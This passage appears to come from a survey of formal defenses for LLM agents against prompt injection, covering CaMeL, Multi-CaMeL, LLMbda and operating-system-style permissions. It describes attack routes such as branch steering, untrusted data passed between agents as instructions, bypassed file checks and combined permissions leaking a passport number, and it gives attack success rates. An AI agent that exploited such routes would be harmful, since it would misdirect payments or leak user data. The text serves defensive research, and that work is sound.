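Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Let $x$ be the trusted input and $z$ the untrusted text. Let $R(x)$ be the set of all runs that the program written for $x$ allows, with every value that untrusted text could supply for a tool's inputs. Control-flow integrity then means that

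$$\text{run}(x,z) \in R(x) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

and so the designer's payoff is never lower than that of the worst run in the set:

$$\min_{z}\ u\big(\text{run}(x,z)\big)\ \ge\ \min_{r\in R(x)} u(r).$$

This is a lower bound that testing can't provide, and it holds even for wordings nobody has thought of. But the bound is only as high as the outcome of the worst run the program allows. In the invoice example, hidden text may still change the amount and the account number, because the program takes both from the invoice. If the program says to book a second hotel when the first is full, false information about the first can trigger that booking. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and control-flow integrity permits it.

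Security policies can rule out some of these runs, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts the user has approved, but they also make the system less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on the banking tasks in AgentDojo.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only attacks through untrusted data. MaMa's adversary rewrites an agent's instructions, which CaMeL treats as trusted. If such an adversary controlled the planning model, it could write a harmful program that only CaMeL's policies could block.

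### Secure agents that are insecure together

A system of agents that each use CaMeL isn't necessarily secure. Suppose one agent reads a database and returns the result to a coordinating agent, which includes it in an instruction to a messaging agent. The coordinator treats the result as untrusted data, but the messaging agent treats the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore reads any hidden text in the result and may add steps to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents.

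They also proved that the problem is general. They consider systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools, and assume that users can ask an agent to pass the result of one call on to the next. Then any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity for at least one user request. The proof has two cases:

- If the agent that reads the untrusted data has a child, some request makes it put that data into an instruction to the child.
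- If it has a parent, some request makes it return the data to the parent, which then puts it into a second instruction to the same agent.

In both cases, an agent receives untrusted text as an instruction. The proof shows that such requests exist, not that they are common.

Multi-CaMeL gives every call between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the child agent's planning model can't read the data channel. The agents' plans therefore combine into one large plan that depends only on trusted input.

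They tested the two versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs for each model and version. None of the versions used security policies. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
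| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column amounts to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, and all of them crossed from one agent to another in the way the proof describes. A designer who had only the test results might reasonably have ignored them. The proof shows that the gap is structural, so an attacker who targets it can expect to succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. With zero successes in 949 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and this bound applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness, and cite a large test in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model included.

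The structure makes the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already includes that step. None of the tests used security policies, so these losses don't include their effect.

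Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems arranged as a tree, where each agent takes instructions from one parent. All the agents in the BAD-ACTS travel planner can talk to each other, so its designer would have to remove most of the links between them before the guarantee applied.

### Proofs about the program that runs

A proof about a design holds for a running system only if the software enforces what the proof assumes. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to record that one value depends on another, and others in which repeated attempts leak information. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and so inherits the missed dependencies, although it doesn't repeat failed runs. Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL has no general theorem showing that its tracking is correct.

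They built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a property called noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. In simplified form, it says that if two runs have the same trusted input $x$ and differ only in the untrusted texts $z$ and $z'$, every output $o$ that is labelled as trusted has the same probability in both:

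$$\Pr(o \mid x,z) = \Pr(o \mid x,z').$$

The full theorem makes an exception for whether a run finishes. It also applies to secrets, so an observer of the public outputs can learn about them only from whether the run finishes. A computer checked the proof in the proof language Lean, and the theorem covers the actual program that calls the language model. *PACE* (2026), which blocks or weakens tool calls, uses noninterference as a yardstick but doesn't claim to achieve it.

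Noninterference is stronger than control-flow integrity because it also rules out branch steering, but it is too strong for many useful tasks. For example, a planner that chooses a hotel by its reviews has to let untrusted text affect what it books. LLMbda therefore lets a programmer mark an untrusted value as trusted, and the theorem still protects secrets when this happens. A reviewer can find every place in the code where this is done, but has to decide whether each one is safe.

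On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda was about as useful as CaMeL was without its policy checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem covers only what the labels and policies forbid, so an attack can still succeed through something they allow.

### Permissions like those of an operating system

A designer who can't rebuild an agent system around CaMeL can still limit what the system may do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user of a computer. The tools correspond to the functions an operating system offers programs. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allows or refuses each request.

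Most personal agents don't yet work this way. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, and three similar ones, two of which emphasize security. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also ran file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the checks. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques from operating systems can fix many of these problems, but that some abilities of such agents are insecure by design.

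Permissions guarantee that no text can make the agent cause a certain harm if the software checks every action, the agent can't alter or get around the software, and no combination of permitted actions causes that harm. The last condition is the hardest to check because permissions are usually broad. For example, permission to read passport details and permission to email anyone may each look reasonable, but together they let a planner email a passport number to anyone.

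Limits also have to cover the right period. With the payment tool's cap of \$500 per run, an attacker who can start 40 runs a day can still cause a loss of \$20,000 a day. A daily cap of \$1,000 across all runs would lower the worst daily loss to \$1,000, but it would also block the third \$500 booking of the day, even if no attacker were involved.
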